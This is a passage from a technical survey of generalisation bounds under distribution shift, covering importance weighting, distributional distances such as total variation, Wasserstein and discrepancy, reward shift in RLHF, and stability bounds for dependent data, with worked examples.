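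Since this holds at every point, it also holds on average over Q, so the target risks of the two models differ by at most C·d(W, W′). For kernel methods with the penalty λ‖f‖², Cortes and colleagues prove that C is at most L²κ²/(2λ) for the l₁ distance, the sum of the absolute differences in weight. For the l₂ distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences, C is at most L²κ·√λ_max/(2λ), where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix K of kernel values between training inputs. Uniform stability is a special case. Replacing an example in an unweighted sample moves weight 1/n from one point to another, an l₁ distance of 2/n, which gives β ≤ L²κ²/(λn) as before.

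What remains is to bound the distance between the estimated weights and the true ones. The simplest estimate groups the inputs into clusters and, for each cluster, divides the number of labelled examples by the number of examples in the unlabelled sample. Treat each cluster as a single input x, with selection probability p(x) and estimate p̂(x). With N unlabelled examples, Hoeffding's inequality keeps p̂ within √(ln(2m/δ)/(p₀N)) of p at all m distinct training inputs at once, where p₀ is the probability of the rarest input. The weights are proportional to 1/p, and the error in 1/p is (p − p̂)/(p·p̂). If 1/p and 1/p̂ never exceed T, the weight error is therefore at most T² times the error in p̂, and the final bound is

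|R_Q(A_Ŵ) − R_Q(A_W)| ≤ (L²κ²T²/(2λ))·√(ln(2m/δ)/(p₀N)),

where Ŵ is the estimated weighting and W the true one. The bound shrinks as the rarest input becomes more frequent in the unlabelled sample, but T² makes it very pessimistic. We can produce the two-input example by selecting every example with input 1 and one in sixteen with input 2, which makes T about 16. With N = 10,000 and δ = 5%, the bound on the l₁ error of the weights is about 12, whereas the typical error is about 0.14.

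Kernel mean matching avoids estimating probabilities. It chooses weights between 0 and B, averaging about 1, so that the weighted average of the kernel's feature vectors over the training inputs is as close as possible to their plain average over the unlabelled inputs from Q. For suitable kernels, known as universal, no two distributions have the same average feature vector, so a perfect match would mean that the weighted distribution equals the target one. The true weights already give a close match, up to sampling noise of order √(B²/n + 1/N). The chosen weights match at least as well, so the two sets of weights have nearly the same average feature vector. Turning this into a limit on the distance between the weights means dividing by the square root of K's smallest eigenvalue. If the average weight is exactly 1, the final bound is

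|R_Q(A_Ŵ) − R_Q(A_W)| ≤ (L²κ²/λ)·√cond(K)·√(B²/n + 1/N)·(1 + √(2 ln(2/δ))),

where cond(K) is the ratio of K's largest eigenvalue to its smallest. Training inputs that are nearly the same push the smallest eigenvalue towards zero. In the two-input example many inputs are identical, so the bound is infinite.

Both bounds compare a model trained on estimated weights with one trained on true weights. Bounding the target risk itself still requires the weighted swap. If the empirical risk also uses estimated weights, its error grows by up to M times the l₁ distance between the estimated and true weights.

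Cortes and colleagues tested both estimates on nine regression data sets, using support vector regression with a Gaussian kernel. They hid training examples with a probability that depended on a random direction in the input space. For each data set they tried ten directions and kept the one where the true weights helped most, so the tests favour reweighting. The table shows the mean squared error divided by the variance of the labels.

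| Data set | No weights | True weights | Cluster estimate | Kernel mean matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 0.654 | 0.551 | 0.623 | 0.709 |
| Bank32nh | 0.903 | 0.610 | 0.635 | 0.691 |
| Bank8fm | 0.085 | 0.058 | 0.068 | 0.079 |
| Cal-housing | 0.395 | 0.360 | 0.375 | 0.595 |
| Cpu-act | 0.673 | 0.523 | 0.568 | 0.518 |
| Cpu-small | 0.682 | 0.477 | 0.408 | 0.531 |
| Housing | 0.509 | 0.390 | 0.482 | 0.469 |
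| Kin8nm | 0.594 | 0.523 | 0.574 | 0.704 |
| Puma8nh | 0.685 | 0.674 | 0.641 | 0.903 |

The cluster estimate, which used the leaves of a decision tree as clusters, reduced the average error on all nine data sets. Kernel mean matching reduced it on five and increased it on four, and its results varied much more between runs. Part of the reason may be that Cortes and colleagues kept its settings fixed. Kernel mean matching assigns no weights to held-out examples, so they knew of no principled way to choose the settings by cross-validation.

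### Missing, unbounded and high-dimensional weights

Weighting cannot account for inputs that occur under Q but never under P. If the bank never lends to applicants without a job, and they make up 10% of all applicants, then the true weights average 0.9 and the weighted risk leaves out up to 0.1M of the target risk. Cortes and colleagues rule this out by assuming that every input has some chance of selection. Kernel mean matching would not reveal the problem, because it always forces the weights to average about 1.

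Groups that are merely rare under P can also make the bound loose. Vogel and colleagues consider populations divided into groups with known shares under Q, and estimate the weights by counting each group in the training data. Their bound has a term proportional to 1/ε², where ε is a lower limit on every group's share of the training distribution. In the two-input example, with ε just under 0.2, that term is still about 1.6M at n = 10,000 and 95% confidence, which exceeds the maximum possible loss.

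The density ratio can also be unbounded when P covers all of Q. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where inputs between 0 and 1 are uniform under P and have density −ln x under Q. The weight −ln x grows without limit near 0, so B is infinite and the high-probability bound above gives no guarantee. But the mean squared weight is only 2, so the effective sample size is about n/2.

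To estimate such weights, Liu and colleagues start from the *relative density ratio*, w/(αw + 1 − α), which compares Q with a mixture of P and Q and never exceeds 1/α. They estimate this ratio, cap it, and convert it back into an estimate of w. When all moments of w are finite, their regression method attains a near-optimal rate for every degree of smoothness they consider, provided that the number of unlabelled examples, N, grows at least as fast as n^(1 + 1/(2ι)). Here ι ≥ 1/2 measures how smooth the relative ratio is. In the least smooth case this is n², so a thousand labelled examples would require roughly a million unlabelled ones.

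Many practitioners use the relative ratio as the weight, or raise w to a power below 1. Both choices reduce the noise but add some bias. With α = 1/2, the relative weights in the two-input example are 0.4 and 1.6, and taking the square root of w gives weights in the same proportion. After normalisation, the classifier's estimated risk is 0.175, halfway between its source risk and its target risk. The effective sample size of n examples rises from 0.31n to 0.64n.

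Reweighting becomes less effective in high dimension. Suppose an input consists of ten independent copies of the two-valued input. The mean squared weight is then 3.25¹⁰, or about 131,000, so a million examples have an effective sample size of about eight, even if the weights are known exactly. The weights also become harder to estimate. Kimura and Hino note that density-ratio estimates deteriorate badly when the two distributions are far apart.

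Label shift is easier because w then depends only on the label, so k classes require only k weights. Kimura and Hino describe a method by Lipton and colleagues that finds these weights by solving a system of linear equations built from a classifier's confusion matrix on source data and its average output on target data. For continuous labels, *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) works out how errors in the estimated ratio affect the weighted regression, whereas the earlier optimal rates it cites were derived assuming the true ratio was known.

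### Large neural networks

Weighting often has little lasting effect on a network large enough to fit all its training data. If the network reaches zero loss on every example, its weighted loss is zero whatever the weights. The weighted swap still holds, but the bound reduces to β, which must be at least about 0.9 for the network in Hardt and Recht's random-label experiment.

Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on CIFAR-10 with relative class weights from 1:128 to 128:1. The weights strongly affected early predictions, but by about epoch 230 all the networks labelled roughly half the test images as dogs. A penalty on large parameters partly restored the effect of the weights. This makes sense because a penalised network has to trade some losses against others. Vo also tested covariate shift,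 but accuracy stayed near 50% with and without weights, so that test is weak evidence about the effect of weighting.

Weights can still change what a network learns first. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. With equal weights, the network distinguished the two common classes by step 40 but the two rare ones only at step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class frequency, all four classes improved together by about step 70. In their simplified model, the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to its strength in the label matrix, and weighting evens out those strengths. The final solution is the same with or without weights, so the benefit depends on stopping early.

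Other researchers estimate the weights while the network trains. In *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare the network's losses on each training batch with its losses on a small labelled sample from Q, adjust the weights slightly, and then update the network. They therefore compare single numbers instead of high-dimensional images. They tested the method on ImageNet, which contains over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, after changing 40% of the training labels at random. With 20,000 correctly labelled images as the target sample, kernel mean matching raised accuracy from 57.66% to 64.73%, and a version based on another measure of divergence reached 65.86%.

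This is a substantial gain, but the shift suits weighting well. The ideal weights are 0 for wrong labels and 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 for correct ones, so B is small. Fang and colleagues prove that training converges to a point where the gradient of the weighted loss is zero. This theorem does not bound the target risk.

Reinforcement learning often trains a language model on text that a slightly older version generated. Both versions assign an explicit probability to every token (a word or part of a word), so the weights need no estimation. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks these weights for Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The effective sample size fell below half the batch at step 11, when the average log-ratio per token was −0.15. If the log-ratios had followed a normal distribution, this would not have happened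 until the average reached −0.35.

Weighting whole texts requires multiplying the ratios of all their tokens, which can cause the same exponential growth as in the ten-input example. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports strong results from using such products in fine-tuning. But a stability bound would need the weighted loss to estimate the target loss accurately, and good results after training don't show that it does.

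## Adding a distance between training and test distributions

The most common way to extend a stability bound to a new distribution is to train without reweighting the sample, keep the stability bound for the training distribution P, and bound the shift term by a distance between P and the test distribution Q. This works even where the density ratio is infinite, but more training data from P does not reduce the added term.

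### Total variation

The total variation distance TV(P, Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. It is 0 when the distributions are equal and 1 when they never produce the same examples. For any model f whose loss lies between 0 and M,

R_Q(f) − R_P(f) = Σ (Q(z) − P(z))·ℓ(f, z) ≤ M·Σ max(Q(z) − P(z), 0) = M·TV(P, Q).

The inequality drops the examples that are less likely under Q, whose terms are never positive, and replaces the loss on all the others with M. The last sum is the difference in probability for the event that z is more likely under Q, which is the largest difference for any event. In *Domain Adaptation*, Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009) state the bound with the l₁ distance, which is twice the total variation, so their version is looser by a factor of 2.

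The bound holds for every f at once. It therefore covers the trained model, and it even covers a Q that someone picks after training. Adding it to the stability bound gives

E[R_Q(A_S)] ≤ E[R_S(A_S)] + β + M·TV(P, Q),

and any of the high-probability bounds on the gap can take the place of β.

In the example of the changed label frequency, the total variation distance is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, while the true shift term is 0.32. The full bound on the target risk is 0.492 for n = 1,000 and 0.490 for n = 1,000,000, while the true value is 0.410. A predictor that always outputs 0 would have a shift term of exactly 0.4, so no bound on the shift term that uses only M and the total variation distance can be below 0.4.

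For the classifier with two inputs, TV is 0.6 and the true shift term is only 0.15. The bound is loose because it allows the loss to vary between 0 and 1, whereas this classifier's average loss is 0.05 on input 1 and 0.30 on input 2. Replacing M with the difference between these averages gives the exact answer, 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. But this requires a good estimate of the error on input 2, and input 2 is rare in the source data.

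Total variation also grows quickly with the number of inputs, reaching 0.96 for ten independent copies of the two-valued input. The bound adds the same penalty even when Q is easier than P. If spam becomes rare, the error of a spam filter that lets everything through falls from 95% to 5%, but the bound still adds a penalty for the distance of 0.9.

### Wasserstein distance

Suppose the training data contain trips of 1, 2, …, 100 km, all equally common, and the new data contain trips of 0.5, 1.5, …, 99.5 km. No trip length appears in both sets, so the total variation distance is 1 and the bound is useless. Yet a model that predicts journey times should do about equally well on both.

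The Wasserstein distance W(P, Q) takes account of how far apart the examples are. Pair each example z from P with an example z′ from Q, in whatever way makes the average distance d(z, z′) smallest; that average is W. If the loss of f changes by at most K per unit of distance, then

R_Q(f) − R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f, z′) − ℓ(f, z)] ≤ K·E[d(z, z′)] = K·W(P, Q).

In the trips example, the inputs contribute only K/2, plus any contribution from differences in the labels. In the label-frequency example, the optimal pairing moves 0.4 of the probability from label 0 to label 1, so W is 0.4. The squared error of a prediction m differs between the two labels by 1 − 2m, which is 0.8 on average. The bound is therefore 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, which equals the shift term.

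K describes how the trained model responds to its input and is generally unrelated to β. In kernel methods, however, increasing λ in the penalty λ‖f‖² lowers the guaranteed values of both. The penalised minimiser has a norm of at most √(M/λ) if the zero function has a loss of at most M, and functions with small norms change slowly between inputs that are similar under the kernel. For a deep network, the smallest provable K may be too large to be useful.

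W is hard to estimate from samples in high dimensions, because even two samples from the same distribution look far apart. Chen and Xia note that this bias shrinks only as N^(−1/d) for N examples in d dimensions. At d = 70, a dimension they use in their simulations, halving the bias would take 2⁷⁰ times as many examples. To correct for it, they split each sample in two, estimate the distance between the halves, and subtract its square from the squared distance between source and target. The corrected estimate stayed accurate in their simulations.

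### Discrepancy

Total variation compares P and Q on every event, including events that make no difference to any model in the class. Mansour and colleagues' *discrepancy* looks only at differences that matter to the class. For two models f and h, let D_P(f, h) be the expected loss of f on P when the predictions of h serve as the labels. In classification this is the probability that f and h disagree. The discrepancy for a class H is

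disc(P, Q) = max over f and h in H of |D_P(f, h) − D_Q(f, h)|.

True labels do not appear in the definition, so anyone can estimate it from unlabelled inputs. This is its great practical advantage.

Two classifiers that call a trip long if it exceeds a threshold disagree only on distances between their thresholds. The numbers of whole-number and half-number distances in any such interval differ by at most one, so the discrepancy is 0.01, although TV is 1. For linear models with squared error and parameter vectors of norm at most 1, the discrepancy is four times the largest absolute eigenvalue of the difference between the two distributions' second-moment matrices. The discrepancy between a standard normal input and one that is −1 or 1 with equal probability is zero, because both have second moment 1.

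Mansour and colleagues prove that the discrepancy between a distribution and a sample of m inputs shrinks roughly as √(log m/m), provided the class is not too rich. The proof applies uniform convergence to pairs of models, so it brings back the dependence on the class that stability avoids. In nearest-neighbour classification, for example, if H contains all classifiers, two of them can disagree on any set, and the discrepancy equals the total variation. Two samples of a continuous input then have an estimated discrepancy of 1 even if they come from the same distribution.

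A small discrepancy alone does not bound the target risk, because the discrepancy does not depend on the labels. Suppose the loss is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, as classification error and absolute error do, and let h be any model in H.

1. By the triangle inequality, R_Q(f) ≤ D_Q(f, h) + R_Q(h).
2. By the definition of discrepancy, D_Q(f, h) ≤ D_P(f, h) + disc(P, Q).
3. By the triangle inequality again, D_P(f, h) ≤ R_P(f) + R_P(h).

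Choosing the best h gives

R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + disc(P, Q) + min over h in H of [R_P(h) + R_Q(h)].

The last term is the *joint error*, which is small only if one model does well on both distributions. Mansour and colleagues attribute this form to work by Ben-David, Blitzer and others from 2007 and 2008. For a trained model, R_P(f) is at most the empirical risk plus a bound on the gap between the two, and stability provides that bound.

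Mansour and colleagues also prove a different version,

R_Q(f) ≤ R_Q(h_Q) + D_P(f, h_P) + disc(P, Q) + D_P(h_P, h_Q),

where h_P and h_Q are the best models in H on the source and the target. Neither version is always better, but theirs counts the unavoidable error only once. If H contained just one model, with a risk of 0.2 on both distributions, their bound would be 0.2 and the older one 0.6.

The label-frequency example has no inputs, so its discrepancy is zero. The shift is entirely in the labels, so no amount of unlabelled data would reveal it.

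### Training on the source instead of the target

For kernel methods with the penalty λ‖f‖², Mansour and colleagues also compare the trained model with the one that the same algorithm would have produced from labelled target data. Let f be the model trained on the source sample S, and f′ the model trained on a target sample T whose labels the learner does not have. Assume the loss is convex, with L and κ as in the bounds for weighted kernel methods, and that a single function in H gives the correct labels in both samples.

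1. Each model minimises its own objective, and the penalty curves both objectives. Hence 2λ‖f − f′‖² ≤ [R_S(f′) − R_S(f)] + [R_T(f) − R_T(f′)].
2. Regroup the right-hand side by model, as [R_T(f) − R_S(f)] − [R_T(f′) − R_S(f′)]. The size of each bracket is at most disc(S, T), the discrepancy between the inputs of the two samples.
3. It follows that ‖f − f′‖ ≤ √(disc(S, T)/λ), and at every point (x, y) the losses of the two models differ by at most Lκ·√(disc(S, T)/λ).

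The same argument bounds β for regularised methods, except that here the whole sample changes instead of one example. The result is a form of distributional stability, with discrepancy as the distance between weightings. It holds at every point, so it also holds on average over Q. Ordinary stability also gives a bound, in terms of β, on the gap between the risk of f′ on Q and its empirical risk on T.

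The square root makes the result weak. With L = κ = M = 1, λ = 0.01 and n = 10,000, replacing one training example changes the discrepancy by at most 1/n. The theorem then bounds the change in loss by 0.1, whereas the direct argument gives β ≤ 0.01. If the discrepancy is as large as λ, the bound is 1 and guarantees nothing. H must also be a ball of bounded norm containing both models, because the discrepancy for squared error over a whole RKHS is usually infinite.

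A further term appears if the labels follow different rules. For squared error, with predictions and labels between −1 and 1, the losses of f and f′ differ by at most

(2κ/λ)·(κe + √(κ²e² + 4λ·disc(S, T))),

where e is the root-mean-square difference between the two labelling functions on the source inputs. With κ = 1, λ = 0.1 and e = 0.01, this is 0.4 even when the discrepancy is zero.

Mansour and colleagues turned the theorem into an algorithm that reweights the source examples to minimise their discrepancy from the target inputs, without needing a density ratio. For threshold classifiers on a line, the optimal weight of a labelled point is the share of unlabelled target points that lie between it and the next labelled point. But if 10% of the target inputs lie between two neighbouring labelled points, no weighting can reduce the discrepancy below 0.1.

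### Generalised discrepancy

The maximum in the discrepancy runs over all pairs of models, including pairs that no sensible algorithm would return. Cortes, Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014), in *Adaptation Algorithm and Theory Based on Generalized Discrepancy*, make it less pessimistic in two ways. They let the weights on the source examples depend on the model f under consideration, and they compare f only with a set H″ of plausible labelling functions. The generalised discrepancy is

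DISC = max over f in H and h in H″ of |D_T(f, h) − R_w(f)|,

where D_T(f, h) is the average loss of f on the target inputs with the predictions of h as labels, and R_w(f) is the weighted source loss of f under the weights chosen for f. These weights may be negative and need not sum to 1. For each f, the best choice makes the weighted loss equal to the midpoint between the largest and the smallest value of D_T(f, h) over H″. The algorithm therefore minimises that midpoint plus λ‖f‖², and the source labels matter only through the choice of H″.

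The resulting bound has the same square-root form, with L·d + DISC in place of the discrepancy. Here d is the largest difference on the target sample between the true labels and the predictions of the closest function in H″. Cortes and colleagues define H″ as the set of functions whose weighted loss on the source labels is below a limit. They prove that the new bound is never larger than the one for discrepancy minimisation, given a loss such as squared error and a suitable limit. It is smaller whenever restricting one member of the pair to H″ reduces the maximum.

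The suitable limit depends on the target labels, so they suggest choosing it with a small labelled target sample. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012) used another refinement, which directly compares the source and target losses of one model. It is tighter still, but it cannot be estimated without the true target labels.

### Unseen domains and unseen tasks

In domain generalisation, the training data come from several distributions, such as several hospitals, and the model has to work in a new one. Zheng (2026), in *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?*, claims an additive bound for this setting. With E training domains of N examples each, the target risk is supposed to exceed the empirical risk by at most

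γ·√(ln(1/δ)/(2EN)) + C·ρ.

The second term is 2√2·M times the average distance between a training domain and a target domain, where the distance is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The quantity γ, which Zheng writes as β, is the most that the empirical risk of one fixed model can change when new data replace one domain's data. It is not uniform stability, because the model is never retrained.

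The proof of the first term contains an error: it applies McDiarmid's inequality and then multiplies the permitted deviation by EN on only one side. The result fails for a fixed classifier that errs with probability close to 1/2 in each of 100 domains, with one example from each domain. Replacing an example changes the empirical risk by at most 0.01, so γ = 0.01, and at 95% confidence the first term is 0.0012. But the number of errors varies like the number of heads in 100 coin tosses, so the source risk exceeds the empirical risk by more than 0.0012 about 46% of the time, although the bound allows at most 5%.

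Zheng then applies the bound to the trained model, arguing that it holds for an arbitrary model. That step is also invalid, because the trained model depends on the data. The paper's claim that a large enough penalty guarantees domain generalisation from small samples is therefore unproven.

An additive bound can still be proved with uniform stability. Replacing each training example with a fresh one from the same domain makes the swap valid within every domain, so the expected gap between the average source risk and the empirical risk is at most β. Adding M times the average total variation between the training domains and the target then gives a bound on the target risk. Zheng acknowledges that the distance term cannot be controlled when the target is unavailable during training. Expansion functions are one attempt to avoid this term by comparing features instead of whole distributions.

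*Generalization of Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar, 2021) uses stability to derive a bound for meta-learning, which trains on many tasks so that a model can adapt quickly to another. The method it studies looks for starting parameters that a few gradient steps can adapt to each task. The paper defines a version of stability that accounts for both the number of tasks, m, and the number of examples per task, n. When the test task is one of the training tasks and the losses are strongly convex, the expected excess risk is of order 1/(mn). For an unseen task, the bound also has a term that depends on the total variation distance between its distribution and those of the training tasks, and more examples from the training tasks do not reduce this term.

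### Reward shift in language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that score well under a reward model, which in turn learns from human preferences. The reward model's training data usually come from earlier versions of the language model. As training changes the responses, the reward model has to judge text unlike the text it learned from. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the resulting error. Let P be the distribution of prompts and responses on which the reward model was trained, Q the distribution that the current language model produces, and r(z) the error of the reward model on z. Then

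|E_Q[r]| = |E_P[w·r]| ≤ √(E_P[w²])·√(E_P[r²]).

The first factor is the square root of the mean squared weight, which also determines the effective sample size under reweighting. In the two-input example, this factor is about 1.8, so a root-mean-square reward error of 0.1 on P means the average error on Q is at most 0.18. With ten such inputs, the factor is about 360, so the bound is useless for rewards between 0 and 1.

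Here the distance multiplies the reward model's error on P. If P covers Q, a model with no error on P also has none on Q, whereas a total variation term would add the same penalty for any model. Tang and colleagues therefore recommend collecting preference data closer to what the current model produces. The error on P is hard to measure, since it compares the learned reward with a true reward that preference labels reflect only indirectly.

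Their full bound adds a sampling term and a term for clipping, a common approximation in the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. Collecting more prompts shrinks only the sampling term. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality for a fixed model and a PAC-Bayes bound for a trained one, and doesn't rely on stability. The PAC-Bayes bound grows as training moves a distribution over models further from one fixed in advance.

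*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses uniform stability. It assumes that the reward is linear in known features and that the training prompts come to cover the feature space as their number n grows. It then bounds the shortfall of the model that does best on the training prompts at order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. The bound has no shift term, because the paper takes the true rewards as given and draws training and test prompts from one distribution. In principle, one could use this result for the sampling error and Tang and colleagues' inequality for the reward shift, if the reward model were linear and trained on separate data.

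### Robustness to the input instead of the sample

*Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness* (Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) starts from a different property of the trained model, the sharpness of the minimum, which is how steeply the training loss rises around the final parameters. It connects sharpness with robustness, which is how little the loss changes when the example changes.

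Robustness can limit the shift term. Suppose the possible examples are divided into cells, and the loss of f varies by at most ε within each cell. The shift term of f is then at most ε plus M times the total variation distance between the cell probabilities under the training and test distributions. In the trips example, cells one kilometre wide can each contain one training distance and one test distance. The cell probabilities are then the same under both distributions, so the shift term is at most ε.

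Neither robustness nor stability implies the other. An algorithm that always returns the same wildly fluctuating function has β = 0 but is not robust. A parity rule that made the same prediction at every input would be perfectly robust but would still have β = 1. The sharpness-based bound is therefore an alternative to a stability bound on the shift term.

### Estimating the change in labels

The joint error contains R_Q(h), so estimating it requires target labels. Chen and Xia replace it with their measure of concept shift, which remains meaningful where P and Q do not overlap. They pair source inputs with nearby target inputs by a smoothed version of the Wasserstein pairing, and measure how far apart the label distributions are within each pair. Their bound is

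R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + K_f·K₁·(input shift) + K₂·(label shift),

where K_f limits how fast the model's output changes with its input, and K₁ and K₂ limit how fast the loss changes with the output and with the label.

Chen and Xia call the bound estimable, but estimating it requires labelled examples from both distributions and a known K_f. Their estimate of the label shift also counts label noise as shift, because it compares individual labels instead of label distributions. In the label frequency example, a random source label differs from a random target label half the time, so the estimate is 0.5, while the true distance is 0.4. If the labels were fair coin flips under both distributions, the estimate would still be 0.5, even though there was no shift. Chen and Xia prove that this bias cannot exceed a limit set by the label noise, which they expect to be small in practice.

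They tested the method on enzyme stability data, where thousands of entrants in a public competition had struggled to predict results for a new enzyme family. They trained a small network on the largest family and computed the bound for each of the other 179. Across families, the errors tended to lie just below the bound.

Anyone who has labelled target data can also estimate the target risk directly. With 1,000 held-out examples and losses between 0 and 1, the true risk is at most 0.039 above the average loss, with 95% confidence, and the calculation needs no Lipschitz constant. Chen and Xia's bound is mainly useful for diagnosing how much of the error may be due to the inputs and how much to the labels. Their proof does not use stability, though a stability bound could supply the estimate of R_P(f).

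### When a small distance is not enough

Ben-David, Lu, Luu and Pál (2010) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no argument can do without the joint error in general. They consider learners with labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and three assumptions: the input distributions are close in discrepancy, some model in the class has low error on both distributions, and covariate shift holds. If either of the first two assumptions is dropped, the remaining two cannot guarantee success.

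The two labellings of a region that P never reaches show why it matters that the source and target distributions are close. Covariate shift holds, and if the class contains both labellings, one of its models is perfect on both distributions. But no learner can tell which labelling is correct, because it sees no labels from that region.

The trips show that a small distance between the distributions does not guarantee a low target error. Suppose that source trips of an even number of kilometres have label 1 and those of an odd number have label 0. The target trips all have half-number lengths, and they all have label 1 in one world and label 0 in another. The discrepancy for threshold classifiers is only 0.01, and covariate shift holds because no trip length occurs in both distributions. In each world some threshold classifier is perfect on the target. But a learner sees the same source labels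 and target inputs in both worlds, so its expected target error is at least 1/2 in one of them. The joint error is about 0.5, since no threshold classifier does much better than chance on the source.

Ben-David and colleagues also prove that reweighting by the target inputs can greatly improve the result in one problem and badly damage it in another, even though the learner sees the same data in both. Cortes and colleagues, in their work on generalised discrepancy, reply that such negative results depend on cases where no model in the class fits the source data well, which a learner can detect from source labels alone. But a good fit on the source does not guarantee a good fit on the target. If every source trip had label 1 and every target trip label 0, a threshold classifier would fit the source perfectly and be wrong on every target trip.

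## Training data that are dependent, mixed or generated

The i.i.d. assumption can also fail within the training sample. The examples may depend on one another, like consecutive readings from one sensor, or come from different distributions, like records from several hospitals. The swap proof fails when examples are dependent, and correcting it adds new terms to the bound. Having several distributions causes no problem as long as the test distribution is their average. Most of the resulting bounds therefore still concern test error on the distribution that produced the training data.

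### Dependence that fades with time

The labels in the earlier example, which are 1 with probability 0.1, become dependent if each one copies the previous label with probability 0.9 and is otherwise drawn afresh from P. Every label still has distribution P, but equal labels come in long runs. The sequence is *stationary*, meaning that its joint distribution doesn't change over time. It is also *mixing*, since labels far apart in time are almost independent.

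Two coefficients measure this dependence. The φ-mixing coefficient φ(k) is the most that any past event can change the probability of an event k or more steps later. The weaker β-mixing condition averages over possible pasts instead of taking the worst one; we write its coefficient as ν(k) because β denotes stability. In the example, a label is copied k times in a row with probability 0.9^k, which gives φ(k) = 0.9·0.9^k and ν(k) = 0.18·0.9^k.

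If the algorithm predicts the mean of 1,000 such labels, β is still below 0.002, but the expected gap, measured on a label from the distant future, is 0.0034. That gap is about nineteen times its value for independent labels and exceeds β, so the i.i.d. bound does not hold here.

Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2008), in *Stability Bounds for Stationary φ-mixing and β-mixing Processes*, repair the swap with independent blocks, a technique that goes back to Bernstein in 1927:

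1. Delete the b examples on either side of z_i, and the last b examples before the test point. Counting a deletion like a replacement, each one changes the loss by at most β.
2. Replace the remaining blocks with independent blocks that have the same distributions. Each break between blocks changes an expected loss by at most M·ν(b).
3. Swap z_i with the test point. This is now valid, because z_i is independent of the other examples and has the same distribution as the test point.

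The expected gap is then at most

(6b + 1)β + 3M·ν(b).

Deleting more examples weakens the dependence but changes the model more. In the example, the best choice for n = 1,000 is b = 15, which gives a bound of 0.29. For n = 1,000,000 it is b = 80, which gives 0.0011. Both bounds are valid but far above the true gap.

A bound with high probability also needs a replacement for McDiarmid's inequality. Mohri and Rostamizadeh use a version by Kontorovich and Ramanan for φ-mixing sequences, which multiplies the permitted deviation by Δ = 1 + 2(φ(1) + φ(2) + …). For a test point independent of the sample, their argument gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

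|R_P(A_S) − R_S(A_S)| ≤ (6b + 1)β + 6M·φ(b) + Δ·(2β + M/n)·√(n ln(2/δ)/2).

With n = 10,000, M = 1, β = 1/n and δ = 1%, the bound is about 0.05 for independent data. It rises to 0.15 if each label is copied from the previous one with probability 0.5, and to 0.88 if that probability is 0.9.

Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2008) also try to bound the loss when the test point is the next observation, as in forecasting, but their proof establishes the bound only on average over samples, not with high probability. In the copying example, 10% of samples end with the label 1. The next label is then 1 with probability 0.91, so a prediction near 0.1 has an expected loss of about 0.74, while the empirical risk is about 0.09. This proportion of samples stays the same however large n is, yet their theorem implies that the probability of such a gap tends to zero. They wrongly apply an inequality about the average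 over samples to each sample separately. Leaving some time between the sample and the test point solves the problem, because a test point k steps after the sample adds at most M·φ(k) to the bound, or about 0.005 for k = 50.

Under the weaker β-mixing condition, Mohri and Rostamizadeh cut the sample into alternating long and short blocks, drop the short ones and treat each long block as one independent example. With μ long blocks separated by short blocks of length b, this adds (μ − 1)·ν(b) to the probability that the bound fails. If ν(k) falls as k^(−r) with r > 1 and β is of order 1/n, their bound shrinks as n^(1/(2(r+1)) − 1/4). For r = 3 that is n^(−1/8), so reducing the bound tenfold takes a hundred million times as much data. Part of this slowness comes from the proof, which applies McDiarmid's inequality as if there were n independent terms, when there are only μ blocks. Using μ instead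 and choosing new block lengths improves the rate for r = 3 to n^(−1/4).

These bounds require a known upper limit on the mixing coefficients, which is rarely available outside special cases such as Gaussian or Markov processes. They also require stationarity, so they do not cover a spam filter whose incoming mail changes from year to year.

### Moving the stability requirement to an online learner

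Chatterjee, Mukherjee and Sethi (2024), in *Generalization Bounds for Dependent Data using Online-to-Batch Conversion*, bound the gap for mixing data without assuming that the training algorithm is stable. They compare it with an online learner that exists only in the proof. This learner goes through the training examples in order and picks a distribution over models before it sees each one. Let the cost of a model f at step t be ℓ(f, z_t) − R(f), where R is the risk on the test distribution. The average cost of the trained model A_S is then its generalisation gap with the sign reversed, so

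R(A_S) − R_S(A_S) = (online regret)/n − (average cost of the online learner).

Here the online regret is the online learner's total cost minus the total cost of A_S.

With i.i.d. data, the online learner chooses before it sees each example, so its expected cost is zero at every step and only the regret and some noise remain. With dependent data, the expected cost need not be zero, because past examples carry some information about the next one. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore pair the choice made at step t with an example several steps later, which is almost independent of it. This works only if the online learner changes its choice slowly, so they require a limit on the Wasserstein distance between its successive distributions. They prove that exponentially weighted averaging, a standard method that gives less weight to models with high past costs, meets this requirement.

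For data that mix fast enough, the resulting bound is of order

(KL + C·log n + √(log n · log(1/δ)))/√n,

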